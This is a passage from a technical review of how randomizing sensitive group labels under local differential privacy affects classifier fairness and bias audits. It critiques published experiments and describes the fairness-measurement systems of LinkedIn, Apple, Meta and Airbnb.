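| COMPAS, low risk of reoffending | Black defendants, 60% | 24% | 0.21 to 0.15 | Non-black defendants' rate fell |
| LSAC, passing the bar exam | Black candidates, 6% | 94% | 0.13 to 0.09 | Black candidates' rate rose |
| Adult, high income | Women, 32% | 82% | Fell slightly | Women's rate rose from 0.91 to 0.93 |
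| German Credit, repaying the loan | Women, 31% | 71% | Unstable | Women's rate rose slightly |

On COMPAS, noise reduced the gap by leveling down. Fewer non-black defendants received a low-risk prediction, while the rate for black defendants did not change. Reporting only the gap would hide the fact that no group received more favorable predictions.

The majority-vote model plausibly explains why COMPAS differs from the others. Once the noise is strong enough, people with the same features all get the decision that suits the majority of the two groups combined. In COMPAS, most outcomes are negative and the disadvantaged group is the larger one, so this decision is more often a rejection. In LSAC, nearly all outcomes are positive and the disadvantaged group is tiny. The groups' sizes help determine who gains or loses, even though, as Makhlouf and Arcolezi stress, their theorems about the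 direction in which the gap moves hold whichever group is the minority.

The German Credit results followed no steady trend as the noise increased. Makhlouf and Arcolezi attribute this to a failure of uniform discrimination. Women repaid more often than men among people with a poor credit history (89% versus 79%) but less often among those with a good one (59% versus 68%). They add that credit history may have been a bad choice of explanatory feature.

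This explanation is incomplete, because a majority in all four of these categories repaid. A majority-vote classifier that knew only sex and credit history would accept everyone, with or without noise. Most COMPAS defendants had a high-risk score whatever their race and number of prior offenses, so a classifier with only that information would predict high risk for everyone. The measured gaps must come from other features, for which the researchers did not check the assumptions. The experiments show that the gap often shrinks in practice, but they are a weak test of the theorems.

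Accuracy hardly changed on the real datasets but fell by up to 20 percentage points on the synthetic ones, which the researchers had built to make the group label highly informative.

### Randomizing several attributes

Two earlier studies by overlapping teams randomized other personal information as well as the group label. In *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023) tested seven local methods, including k-ary randomized response. They randomized four attributes in each of three datasets, trained a classifier based on decision trees and averaged 20 runs. On Adult, where they set the threshold for high income at $26,000, the strongest noise reduced the difference between men's and women's rates from 0.37 to about 0.34 and raised the ratio of women's rate to men's from 0.44 to about 0.48. The classifier lost about 1% on each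 measure of performance.

These gains are small, and part of the pattern probably comes from how the researchers divided ε among the attributes. One method gave each attribute an equal share. The other, which they proposed, gave each attribute a share in proportion to its number of possible values. In Adult, they counted 2 values for gender, 5 for race, 41 for country and 74 for age. With a total ε of 8, gender gets an ε of 2 under the equal division, and the device keeps the true gender 88% of the time. Under the proportional division, gender gets only 0.13, and the device keeps the true gender 53% of the time.

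The researchers report that the proportional division kept the Adult classifier slightly fairer at every privacy level they tried. Even at their weakest privacy setting, a total ε of 50, gender's share was only 0.82, so the classifier never received a reliable gender label.

*On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2023) compared randomizing the group label alone with randomizing several attributes. On COMPAS, randomizing race alone reduced the gap from 0.23 to 0.15, close to the later result. Randomizing race, gender and age as one combined attribute reduced it to zero. On a synthetic dataset, randomizing all the attributes combined removed the gap at ε = 2, while randomizing the group label alone removed it only at ε = 0.1.

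They attribute the difference to proxies, since a classifier can use accurate values of other attributes in place of a noisy group label. But the same total ε also adds more noise to the group label when it covers more attributes. On the synthetic dataset, which has 12 combinations of values, the combined method at ε = 2 reports the correct group about 67% of the time, compared with 88% when the device randomizes only the group label. The two methods therefore differ in the noise in the group label as well as the noise in its proxies.

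How the attributes are related also matters when the noise is weak. On COMPAS at ε = 4, randomizing each attribute separately left an equal opportunity difference of −0.09, compared with −0.27 for the combined method. On Adult at ε = 8, the combined method did slightly better, leaving a difference of 0.38, compared with 0.43 for separate randomization. The two methods gave similar results when the noise was strong.

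Makhlouf and colleagues also varied the threshold that separates positive from negative outcomes. On Adult, a low income threshold made most outcomes positive, and noise then mainly raised women's rate of favorable predictions. With a high threshold, most outcomes were negative, and noise mainly lowered men's rate. The table of real datasets shows the same pattern, but here only the threshold changes, so this is better evidence that the frequency of positive outcomes determines whether noise raises the disadvantaged group's rate or lowers the advantaged group's.

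The group whose decisions changed most tended to lose the most accuracy, as in the worked examples above. When outcomes were mostly positive or balanced, accuracy fell more for the disadvantaged group. Noise sometimes created a disparity where the original classifier had been almost fair. For example, with the low income threshold, the gap in acceptance rates among people with negative outcomes started small and grew.

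The researchers nevertheless recommend that anyone who wants a fair model with little privacy protection randomize as many sensitive attributes as possible. However, a smaller gap in acceptance rates does not by itself show that a classifier has improved, because a classifier with no useful information about anyone will give everyone the same prediction and have no gap.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, a separate team, later repeated much of the 2023 design on Adult and LSAC, with the same type of classifier, 20 runs and true labels in the test data. Randomized response again left accuracy close to that of a classifier trained on true labels. They mainly studied a different mechanism, designed specifically to reduce unfairness, and they report smaller gaps with it than with randomized response at most privacy levels.

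### Does one group lose more accuracy?

A classifier could accept both groups at equal rates and still make more mistakes about one of them. In *Randomized Response Has No Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Carey, Bhaila and Wu (2023) examined how much accuracy each group loses when the training data contain noise. They randomized outcomes in two image datasets, and outcomes, features or both in two census datasets whose features included sex and race. Unlike the other researchers, they corrected for the noise before or during training.

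They calculated the change in accuracy for each group and took the difference between the two changes. The largest difference was just under 0.12 when they randomized outcomes, 0.064 when they randomized features, and 0.084 when they randomized both. They counted a difference as disparate impact only if it exceeded 0.20, and concluded the effect was negligible.

That 0.20 threshold is lenient. The researchers took it from the four-fifths rule, which concerns a ratio, but here it means a difference of 20 percentage points in accuracy. Noise could lower one group's accuracy by 19 points and leave the other's unchanged without counting as disparate impact. Their measure also ignores the direction of each change, so it would be zero if one group gained 8 points and the other lost 8.

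Some of the differences may not be due to privacy noise. In one experiment on income data, a difference of 0.044 remained at every ε from 1 to 5. At ε = 5, binary randomized response flips fewer than 1% of values, so the correction procedure is a more likely cause than the noise.

Arcolezi and colleagues had already found a substantial effect on accuracy in one dataset, where they predicted whether people in Texas had public health insurance. The original classifier was 17 points more accurate for people with disabilities than for people without them, and local noise widened this difference to 30 points. An extra 13 points would not count as disparate impact by the standard Carey and colleagues used. The titles of both papers deny any disparate impact, a stronger claim than their results support.

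### Why central differential privacy often gave the opposite result

Earlier research on central differential privacy had mostly found that it made classifiers less fair. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) reported that private training reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups and for groups that are complex to model. Where a classifier was already less accurate for one group, private training widened the gap in accuracy.

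The training method in that research, DP-SGD, protects each person's whole record. A neural network learns in many small steps, each using a batch of examples. For each example, the program calculates a gradient, which is the change to the network that would most quickly reduce its error on that example. DP-SGD shortens, or clips, any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which limits how much any one person can influence the network. It then averages the gradients and adds random noise to the average.

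Clipping can also change the direction of the network's update. Suppose that nine majority examples each have a gradient of length 1 pointing north, and one minority example has a gradient of length 9 pointing east. Their average points northeast. Clipping to a maximum length of 1 shrinks the minority example's gradient to a ninth of its length, so the average points almost due north and the network learns mainly from the majority.

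In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022) identified this change of direction as the main cause of the unequal losses. The added noise has no preferred direction, so its effects tend to cancel out over many steps, whereas errors from clipping can accumulate. They tested this without added noise on images of handwritten digits in which 8s were rare. Accuracy on 8s was 93.5% when clipping affected only the length of each step and 84.1% when it affected only the direction. For 2s, which were common, the figures were 99.0% and 96.8%.

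Randomizing group labels leaves each person's features and outcome unchanged and at full weight in the training data. Nothing is clipped, so the classifier does not learn less from people with unusual records. It only becomes less able to treat the two groups differently. If the different treatment mostly harmed group 0, the gap shrinks.

The choice of metric also explains part of the apparent conflict. Studies of central privacy mostly compared accuracy, while studies of local privacy mostly compared acceptance rates. When Arcolezi et al. and Makhlouf et al. looked at accuracy, they too found cases in which noise lowered it more for one group.

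Results from newer work on central privacy are less uniform. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of DP-SGD varied with the dataset and the metric. On the Adult dataset, it widened the difference in accuracy between men and women but not the difference in AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. Other researchers had suggested in 2023 that choosing training settings specifically for private models would largely remove the unfairness. Demelius and colleagues found that this did not work reliably, although it often improved the balance between accuracy and fairness.

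Studies of the same dataset can even find opposite effects. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) reports that differentially private models trained on COMPAS had a gap in acceptance rates of 0.24 with strong privacy and 0.07 at ε = 10, whereas Makhlouf and Arcolezi found that stronger privacy for the group label reduced the gap on COMPAS. The two studies' values of ε are not directly comparable if one covers a whole record and the other a single yes-or-no attribute.

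Makhlouf and Arcolezi cite a proof by Mangold and colleagues that central privacy's effect on fairness shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for a model of fixed size, where n is the number of training records. The effect of uncorrected noise in group labels does not shrink this way, because the noise changes the pattern that the classifier learns. With margins of 0.05 and −0.10 and p = 0.60, a majority-vote classifier trained on a million people would still reject both groups, and would do so more consistently than one trained on 10,000.

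## Reducing unfairness with randomized group labels

In the experiments above, the noise narrowed the gap as a side effect. Developers can also use randomized labels to make a classifier fairer on purpose, either by correcting for the noise during training or by choosing noise that shrinks the disparity. Below, A = 1 again denotes the minority.

### Training under a fairness constraint

A developer can train a classifier to make as few errors as possible while keeping the gaps between groups below a limit. Mozannar and colleagues do this for equalized odds with an existing method that works in rounds. In each round, the program trains a classifier, then raises the penalty on any gap above the limit. The final model picks one of these classifiers at random for each decision.

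The simplest approach is to treat reported labels as true. The limit then applies to the gaps between reported groups, which randomization has shrunk, as in a naive audit. At ε = ln 3, a program with a limit of 0.05 would leave the classifier in the running example unchanged, because its shrunken gaps are already within the limit.

Lamy and colleagues solve this by multiplying the limit by the shrinkage factor and then training as usual. For qualified applicants, a limit of 0.05 becomes 0.009. This removes the bias but not the sampling error. With 10,000 training records, the measured gap among the qualified has a standard error of about 0.013, which is larger than the reduced limit of 0.009. Training makes the problem worse because it searches through many classifiers, some of which will meet the limit only by luck.

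Mozannar and colleagues prove bounds on the true gap and the error rate for this kind of training. The bound on the gap grows with the amount of noise and with how easily the model can fit random patterns. The bound on the error rate does not depend on ε, so strong privacy can leave the classifier accurate but unfair.

### Adjusting the predictions afterwards

The developer adds a second step to reduce the remaining gap. The two-step procedure comes from *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), which concludes that adjusting a finished classifier is not enough and that fairness must also be part of training. The developer trains a base classifier on half of the data under the constraint, without using the reports as inputs, then adjusts its predictions using the other half.

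The adjustment follows *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), in which the final decision depends only on the original prediction and the person's group. Here the reported label replaces the true one, so the developer has to choose four probabilities s(ŷ, z), one for accepting people with each combination of base prediction ŷ and report z. New applicants must therefore send a report too. Without one, the developer can use only the base classifier.

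Equalizing the rates of the reported groups would not work, because the final decision depends on Z. The developer instead calculates how the four numbers affect the true groups. A member of true group a with base prediction ŷ has an acceptance probability of

p × s(ŷ, a) + (1 − p) × s(ŷ, 1 − a)

The developer combines these probabilities with the base classifier's corrected rates to get the final rates for each true group. A standard optimization program then finds the four probabilities that minimize errors while keeping the gaps between the true groups' rates small.

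Suppose the developer applies this step to the classifier in the running example, with enough data to know the rates exactly, and requires both gaps to be zero. At p = 0.75, the best solution is to accept:

| Base prediction | Reports 1 | Reports 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 100% | 62% |
| Reject | 11% | 0% |

The next table compares the results with those of the same adjustment using true labels.

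| | Before adjustment | Adjusted with true labels | Adjusted with reported labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified minority accepted | 60% | 62.5% | 57.5% |
| Qualified others accepted | 80% | 62.5% | 57.5% |
| Unqualified minority accepted | 10% | 15.6% | 16.4% |
| Unqualified others accepted | 20% | 15.6% | 16.4% |
| Wrong decisions | 20.2% | 26.3% | 29.2% |

Qualified minority applicants gain slightly with true labels but lose with reported labels, even though the gap is gone. The noise in the reported labels limits how differently the classifier can treat the true groups, so the classifier can reach parity only by making more mistakes.

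The adjustment also makes the final classifier harder to audit. Among qualified applicants, the measured gap would be +0.29 although the true gap is zero. Dividing by the shrinkage factor would give an impossible gap of 1.6. To find the true gap, an auditor would have to start from the base classifier's corrected rates and the four acceptance probabilities.

Applicants also gain by claiming minority membership. Someone whom the base classifier accepts has a 90% chance of final acceptance after entering "minority" in the app, and 71% after entering "majority". If many majority applicants enter "minority" for this reason, the correction will no longer be accurate. The method may also face a legal obstacle, since Lamy and colleagues note that the law commonly forbids using the group label to make decisions.

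Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 records. They used logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The group label was gender. They trained on 75% of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated this for 10 random splits.

The two-step classifier had a smaller equalized odds violation than the base classifier at every ε tested. It was also less accurate, but its accuracy improved as ε increased. The base classifier lost accuracy only at larger ε, because the fairness constraint had no effect at small ε. The experiment compares the method only with its own first step, so it does not show whether Lamy and colleagues' scaled limit would have done as well.

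Their main theorem guarantees that the final classifier's gap does not depend on the flexibility of the model, but the noise now affects the bound on errors. Like their bound for auditing, the guarantee on the gap is very loose. With 10,000 records in the running example, it limits the gap to about 430, although no gap can exceed 1.

### Choosing noise that shrinks the disparity

In a November 2025 paper, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh use the noise to reduce unfairness. They start with a dataset of past outcomes and no classifier. They look for the device that makes the shrinkage factor κ as small as possible, whereas an auditor wants κ to be large.

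A device that keeps every label with probability 1/2 would make κ zero, but its reports would be useless. To exclude it, they require the device to have exactly the chosen ε and to keep each group's labels with probability at least 1/2. The best device under these conditions keeps the larger group's labels with probability 1/2 and the smaller group's with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2. At ε = ln 3, the second probability is 5/6. The expected counts for the running example are:

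| | Minority (qualified) | Others (qualified) | Qualified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 833 (333) | 4,500 (2,250) | 48.4% |
| Report 0 | 167 (67) | 4,500 (2,250) | 49.6% |

The measured gap in outcomes is −0.012, compared with −0.021 for ordinary randomized response, and κ falls from 0.21 to 0.12. The true gap is still −0.10.

Other methods change the recorded outcomes instead. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes one called massaging. In the running example, it would relabel 90 unqualified minority applicants as qualified and 90 qualified majority applicants as unqualified, choosing borderline cases. Both groups would then have a recorded qualification rate of 49%. *FairRR* (2024) flips outcomes at random, with probabilities that depend on the person's group and outcome. These methods remove the gap between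 the true groups in the training data, but they require true group labels and make some recorded outcomes false.

A programmer can build the unequal device by running ordinary randomized response and then changing some of the reported zeros to ones. At ε = ln 3, the programmer changes one third of them, which reduces the number of zeros from 250 to 167 among minority applicants and from 6,750 to 4,500 among everyone else. As with every binary device, the extra processing can only discard information.

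The device is optimal only among those with exactly the same ε. In the running example, ordinary randomized response with ε of about 0.65 has the same κ of 0.12, but it gives people a stronger privacy guarantee and produces about 3,430 wrong labels instead of 4,667. A developer who wants a smaller measured gap could therefore lower ε.

The result also depends on the rule that each group must keep at least half of its labels. A device that kept 90% of minority labels and 30% of majority labels would also have an ε of ln 3, but its κ would be 0.09.

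### The cost to measurement

An auditor can still correct for the unequal device, but the estimate is much less precise. With 10,000 applicants and ε = ln 3, the standard error of the gap in acceptance rates rises from 0.053 under ordinary randomized response to 0.087. The 95% interval around a gap of −0.20 would run from −0.37 to −0.03, and the auditor would need 2.7 times as many applicants to match the precision of ordinary randomized response.

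Weakening privacy improves the estimate's precision only a little. As ε grows, the device approaches the single coin that can force only a "yes", and half of the majority's labels remain wrong. The standard error can't fall below 0.058, so even with almost no privacy for people who report 0, the estimate would be less precise than one from ordinary randomized response at ε = ln 3.

An organization can avoid this conflict by collecting ordinary randomized responses and keeping them for audits. For training, it can copy them and change a third of the zeros in the copy to ones. The copy has the same distribution as reports from the unequal device, and creating it does not weaken anyone's privacy, because the program never uses the true labels.

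### Results for trained classifiers

When Ghoukasian and Asoodeh tested their device on Adult and LSAC, with gender as the group, it was about as accurate as ordinary randomized response. Its advantage in fairness grew with ε, with the gaps in acceptance rates and in equal opportunity nearly halving on LSAC and falling by at least 2% on Adult. This is unsurprising because ordinary randomized response approaches the true labels as ε grows, while the unequal device still completely randomizes the larger group's labels.

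They also tested their device in Mozannar and colleagues' two-step method on 20 random splits. On LSAC, it gave a smaller equalized odds violation at most values of ε, with similar accuracy. On Adult, it did so only at larger values of ε. At smaller values, accuracy was higher but the violation was larger. Mixed results are plausible because the second step relies on corrected rates, which the unequal device makes less precise.

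Finally, they compared the device at ε = 1 with two fairness methods that do not randomize group labels. FairProjection adjusts a trained classifier's predictions to meet a fairness target, and FairBalance weights training examples to balance the outcomes within each group. The table gives averages over 30 random splits, with the other method's result first in each cell and the unequal device's second. The mean equalized odds gap is the average of two gaps, one among people with positive outcomes and one among people with negative outcomes.

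| Dataset and other method | Accuracy | Gap in acceptance rates | Equal opportunity gap | Mean equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, FairProjection | 86.1% / 86.1% | 11.5 / 11.0 | – | 6.7 / 5.8 |
| COMPAS, FairProjection | 68.1% / 68.1% | 26.8 / 24.3 | – | 22.3 / 20.2 |
| Bank Marketing, FairBalance | 84.5% / 90.1% | – | 8.6 / 3.7 | 2.3 / 2.7 |
| Student Performance, FairBalance | 91.7% / 91.6% | – | 5.8 / 5.1 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
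| German Credit, FairBalance | 70.4% / 76.3% | – | 19.7 / 19.7 | 17.2 / 20.6 |

The device did slightly better than FairProjection at the same accuracy, although the confidence intervals overlap on Adult. On COMPAS, a gap of 24 percentage points remained. The device was more accurate than FairBalance on Bank Marketing and German Credit, but its mean equalized odds gap was larger on both. The confidence intervals for those gaps also overlap.

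The FairBalance figures for Bank Marketing also contain an error. With an equal opportunity gap of 8.6 points, the mean equalized odds gap must be at least 4.3, but the published figure is 2.3.

These comparisons omit the obvious alternative of deleting the group label, which might have given similar results. The experiments therefore do not show that the device's particular probabilities caused the improvement.

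### Does a smaller gap in the data make a classifier fairer?

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh compare optimal classifiers trained on two datasets in which each group makes up the same share. They prove that if the two classifiers are equally accurate, the one trained on the dataset with the smaller gap has a gap in its decisions that is no larger than the other's. A classifier is optimal if no other classifier with the same overall acceptance rate is more accurate and at least as fair, or fairer and at least as accurate.

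Their own device violates the condition on group shares. In the running example, it raises the minority's share from 10% to 53%. The shares before and after randomization can't match at any ε above zero, because the device moves half of the larger group into the smaller one and moves less than half of the smaller group out.

The proof needs equal shares because it uses a result from Kamiran and Calders. They showed that an optimal classifier loses accuracy in proportion to the amount of the dataset's gap that it removes:

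lost accuracy = 2π(1 − π) × reduction in the gap

The factor 2π(1 − π) is 0.18 for the true groups and about 0.50 for the reported ones. To remove the true gap of −0.10, a classifier that otherwise predicts every outcome correctly must accept 90 unqualified minority applicants and reject 90 qualified others. Removing the gap between the reported groups takes only 30 of each.

The theorem's conclusion still holds after the shares change if each gap is measured on the labels used for training. With 30 swaps, a classifier trained on reported labels has no gap between the reported groups, while one trained on true labels still has a gap of −0.067 between the true groups. The formula for κ extends this result to every binary device, as long as neither classifier reverses the gap.

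But fairness depends on the true groups, and training on reported labels can produce a larger true gap than training on true labels. Suppose the classifier trained on reported labels chooses its 30 swaps at random among unqualified people who report 1 and qualified people who report 0. Only about five of the newly accepted applicants belong to the minority, so the true gap is −0.095. The classifier trained on true labels has the same accuracy and a true gap of −0.067. If the classifier trained on reported labels receives true labels when it makes decisions, as in the experiments, its gap is −0.087, which is still larger in magnitude than −0.067.

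The theorem also describes classifiers that are far more accurate than those in the experiments. In the running example, an optimal classifier trained on true labels gets at most 1.8% of decisions wrong, unless it reverses the gap. The classifiers in the table get between 8% and 32% wrong.

The majority-vote model from the previous section explains the experiments better. In its first example, the two groups had margins of +500 and −1,000, and ordinary randomized response at ε = ln 3 left the decisions unchanged. If the first group is the smaller one in the whole dataset, the unequal device changes the margin among people who report belonging to that group to 5/6 × 500 − 1/2 × 1,000 = −83. The classifier then rejects everyone in both groups, which closes the gap by leveling down.

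## Fairness measurement systems that add noise to group data

LinkedIn uses randomized response in a system that checks whether its AI treats US members of different races and ethnicities equally. Apple has added noise to group data for a similar purpose. Meta and Airbnb have built related systems that protect people's privacy in other ways.

### How LinkedIn's system works

About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have answered a voluntary survey about their race or ethnicity, and they are not typical of the rest. About 35% of White respondents and 33% of Black respondents hold senior roles. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) estimates these shares at 23% and 22% for a random sample of US members.

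LinkedIn tried to correct for differences between people who answer the survey and people who don't. Osoba and colleagues report that the corrected estimates were right in direction but unreliable in size, and that each AI system would have needed its own correction. LinkedIn instead fills in the missing data with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, the method described earlier that estimates race from surname and location.

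Two teams take part in each measurement. The testing team holds the group data, and a product team holds the AI system's scores and outcomes. They follow five steps:

1. The testing team randomizes the survey answers with six-category randomized response at ε = 4.5. This changes 5.26% of the answers to one of the other five categories, chosen at random.
2. The team estimates each member's probability of belonging to each category from surname and ZIP code, then combines these estimates with the randomized answers. A survey answer enters as a 1 for the reported category and a 0 for the others.
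3. The team clips the probabilities. It lowers any value above 0.825 to just below that threshold, by a random amount, and spreads the difference over the other categories. This is meant to stop anyone from telling survey answers and estimates apart.
4. The two teams match their records and calculate a result for each group without showing each other their data.
5. They repeat the calculation on about 1,000 bootstrap samples to get a confidence interval for each group.

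Encryption makes the fourth step possible. Each team encrypts its members' IDs with its own key, and the other team then encrypts them again. The order of encryption doesn't change the result, so each member has the same doubly encrypted ID in both files. The testing team matches the records on these IDs and then deletes them.

The product team also encrypts its outcomes, using a method that allows encrypted values to be added together and multiplied by known numbers. The testing team can then multiply each encrypted outcome by a member's group probability and add up the results without reading any outcome. A member with a probability of 0.7 for White and 0.3 for Black contributes 0.7 of their outcome to the White total and 0.3 to the Black total. To hide the totals, the testing team multiplies the numerator and denominator of each group's average by the same random number. The product team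 then decrypts the results and divides them to get the average.

Badrinarayanan and colleagues report that the system can process two files of 20 million records each in under an hour. However, Osoba and colleagues estimate that testing the software cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable program run by one team.

### What LinkedIn found

LinkedIn has published measurements of two AI systems and rated both as having low bias. One system ranks members, and its test compares people in neighboring positions to check whether the lower-ranked person later proved more relevant. If this happened regularly when that person belonged to a disadvantaged group, the system would be ranking that group too low. LinkedIn found no significant sign of this in the top six positions.

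For this test, LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group because six separate groups would have left too few neighboring pairs of each kind. The combined result could hide a bias against Native American members, who are a small part of the group. The test also assumes that neighbors' groups are unrelated, which may be false if the system places similar people next to each other.

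The other system recommends items to members. LinkedIn measured how close to the top each member's most relevant items appeared, and compared the averages for all six groups. The 96% confidence intervals overlapped, so LinkedIn found no significant disparity.

However, every group's average was below 80% of the average for the system's full test data. An overall average can't be higher than the average of every one of its parts, so the full data must include people outside the measurement who got better recommendations. Osoba and colleagues think the likely cause is that LinkedIn had to leave out members in other countries and in some US states with their own privacy laws. The comparison between groups may still be right for the members it covers, but it can't be extended to all the system's users.

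Osoba and colleagues publish neither the intervals nor the sample sizes for these two measurements, so readers can't tell how large a disparity LinkedIn might have missed. The intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the race estimates. Members whose surname and location reveal little about their race count almost equally toward every group, which shrinks the measured gaps.

### Does LinkedIn correct for the flipped answers?

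Osoba and colleagues do not describe a correction for the answers that randomization changed. Badrinarayanan and colleagues listed such a correction as future work in 2024, but the future work described in the 2026 paper does not include it.

The flips probably have little effect on the overall results. If 6% of the members in a measurement have answered the survey and the device changes 5.26% of their answers, the flips alter about 0.3% of all records. Errors in the estimates from surname and location are likely to have a much larger effect.

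The flips matter more for small groups. Suppose 1% of survey respondents are Native American and the randomization moves about 1% of everyone else into that category. Slightly more than half of the respondents listed as Native American would then belong to another group.

Clipping can distort the results more than randomization. It leaves the highest surname-and-location probability unchanged for 90% of members, but it changes every survey answer, because each answer starts as a probability of 1. Suppose all 10,000 applicants in the running example had answered a survey with six categories, and the classifier accepted 30% of the minority and 50% of every other group. Randomization at ε = 4.5 would raise the minority's estimated acceptance rate from 30% to about 32%. If clipping then lowered each 1 to about 0.82 and spread the rest evenly over the other five categories, the estimate would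 rise to about 37%.

LinkedIn tested its encrypted calculation on artificial data and recovered the correct values to within 0.0003. The result shows that the encryption does not corrupt the arithmetic, but does not test the group labels. The researchers made race unrelated to outcomes in the artificial data, so even completely random labels would have given the right answer.

### How private is LinkedIn's system?

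Osoba and colleagues argue that their system gives a stronger privacy guarantee than adding noise to totals, because it protects each person's answer before any calculation. But LinkedIn's testing team randomizes survey answers that the company already holds, so members have to trust LinkedIn with their true answers, as they would in the central model. The local guarantee protects members only from people who see just the randomized records.

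The guarantee is also weak by itself. At ε = 4.5, one record can change the odds that someone belongs to a group by a factor of 90, enough to raise the probability from 10% to 91%.

Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this ε is high and rely on the system's other protections, which include encryption, clipping, minimum group sizes, and deletion of individual data after each measurement. ε does not measure these protections, and some depend on employees following the rules. Encryption keeps each team from seeing the other's data, but both teams work for LinkedIn. Clipping caps the numbers in the file at 0.825, but an observer who knows the procedure can infer that the original value was higher.

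According to Osoba and colleagues, randomization is mainly meant to protect survey respondents when LinkedIn runs many measurements. That protection depends on whether a member's answer gets the same noise each time, which neither paper specifies. LinkedIn recreates the group data for each measurement and then deletes it, which suggests that each measurement adds new noise. If so, the combined ε for two measurements could be 9, and an observer who linked both records to one member could change their odds about that member's true answer by a factor of up to about 8,100.

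Google's RAPPOR avoids this problem by storing the randomized answer. LinkedIn could instead generate each member's noise from a permanent secret key, which would produce the same answer every time without a stored table of answers. But it would have to protect that key, and its current policy is to destroy all keys after each measurement.

### Why LinkedIn does not store randomized labels

An earlier LinkedIn design would have randomized the survey answers, stored them encrypted and decrypted them for each measurement. LinkedIn rejected this plan partly because staff would have worked with readable records that they could link to individual members.

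The company also did not want to risk permanently associating members with incorrect labels, according to Badrinarayanan and colleagues. At ε = 4.5, about one respondent in 19 would have had the wrong race on file.

This objection becomes stronger as privacy improves. With six categories and ε = ln 3, 62.5% of the stored labels would be wrong, and someone who found the table without an explanation might believe them. The objection is weaker when people randomize their own answers, because they can know in advance that the file will contain errors. LinkedIn also still has the true survey answers, so its choice does not remove the more sensitive file.

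### Apple's measurement for digital IDs

In 2022, Apple began letting iPhone users in some US states store a driver's license or state ID in its Wallet app. Users must pass identity checks, and the state decides whether to approve their request. To find out whether the results differ between groups, Apple asks users at the end of set-up to share information such as their age range or sex. Sharing is optional, users can withdraw at any time, and Apple uses the data for only 90 days.

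Villeneuve and colleagues describe this measurement in their report for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of which Apple was a founding partner. Apple uses "differentially private federated statistics", a method that sends a question to many phones. Each phone calculates an answer from its own data, and analysts see only a combined result that includes random noise.

Apple may have used randomized response for IDs in Wallet, but Villeneuve and colleagues do not specify whether the phone or the central server adds the noise, and they give no ε. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* describes the company's general approach as local, with noise added before data leave the device. The noise for IDs in Wallet is therefore probably local too, but it could come from a method other than randomized response. Without knowing the mechanism and ε, outsiders can't calculate how private the reports are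 or how precisely Apple can measure a gap.

The 90-day limit prevents Apple from querying a user's data indefinitely, but time limits make small groups harder to study. Villeneuve and colleagues give the example of a religious sect with 20 members among 500 people. All 20 would have to share their data during the same period for an accurate analysis. Even if they did, randomized response at ε = ln 3 would not give an accurate count, because the estimated size of the sect would have a standard error of about 19 people.

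### Problems that noise does not solve

Partnership on AI discussed Apple's approach with 38 experts in two workshops. They approved of the opt-in and the limited retention period, but concluded that privacy protection alone can't deal with the risks of collecting demographic data.

One problem is the choice of categories. A person who is neither male nor female cannot answer accurately if those are the only options, even if the system keeps the answer private. The categories also determine which biases a company can find. If Apple collected only age range and sex, it could not tell whether the identity checks failed more often for Black users.

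LinkedIn's categories have a similar limitation because they come from a 1997 federal standard that has no separate category for people of Middle Eastern descent. The government added one in 2024, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it. Osoba and colleagues also warn that their method would be difficult to use in the European Union, where countries differ in which ethnic distinctions matter and how they define them.

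The experts also wanted people to understand what a company will do with their data and to have continuing opportunities to refuse. Apple asks users before it includes them, whereas LinkedIn includes members unless they opt out. Asking first respects people's choices better, but it can produce an unrepresentative sample. Villeneuve and colleagues cite research on the US census in which a citizenship question led people to skip more questions and made them less likely to report Hispanic household members. Noise might reassure some of these people, but only if they trust the company's description of it.

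Finding a disparity also does not ensure that anyone will fix it. The experts recommended that companies get support from senior managers and set up a process for dealing with any bias they find. Villeneuve and colleagues consider collecting demographic data unjustifiable without a clear purpose and a plan for using the data responsibly.

The report recommends choosing ε according to the needs of the people most at risk from a biased system. A smaller ε is not always better for them, because it adds more noise, which can hide discrimination against a small group. Members of that group may prefer weaker privacy if it makes the discrimination visible.

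Apple contributes to Partnership on AI's general funding, and an Apple employee was on its board when the report first appeared. The organization says it paid for the study itself. Villeneuve and colleagues did not evaluate how well Apple's measurement worked, and they report no results from it.

### Meta and Airbnb

Meta's Variance Reduction System measures and reduces racial disparities in who sees certain ads. Like LinkedIn, Meta estimates race from surname and location, but it follows the central model and adds noise to the totals, which usually makes the results more accurate.

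Airbnb's Project Lighthouse measures whether hosts accept guests of different perceived races at different rates. An outside partner estimates the guests' race. Airbnb protects guests with k-anonymity, which makes each record match at least k − 1 others on any details that could identify someone. A related rule, p-sensitivity, requires each set of matching records to contain at least p different values of the sensitive attribute. Unlike ε, these rules don't limit how much an observer with other information can learn.

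### The EU rule on sensitive data

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act originally made an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and moved the exception to a new Article 4a. The change took effect on July 27, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

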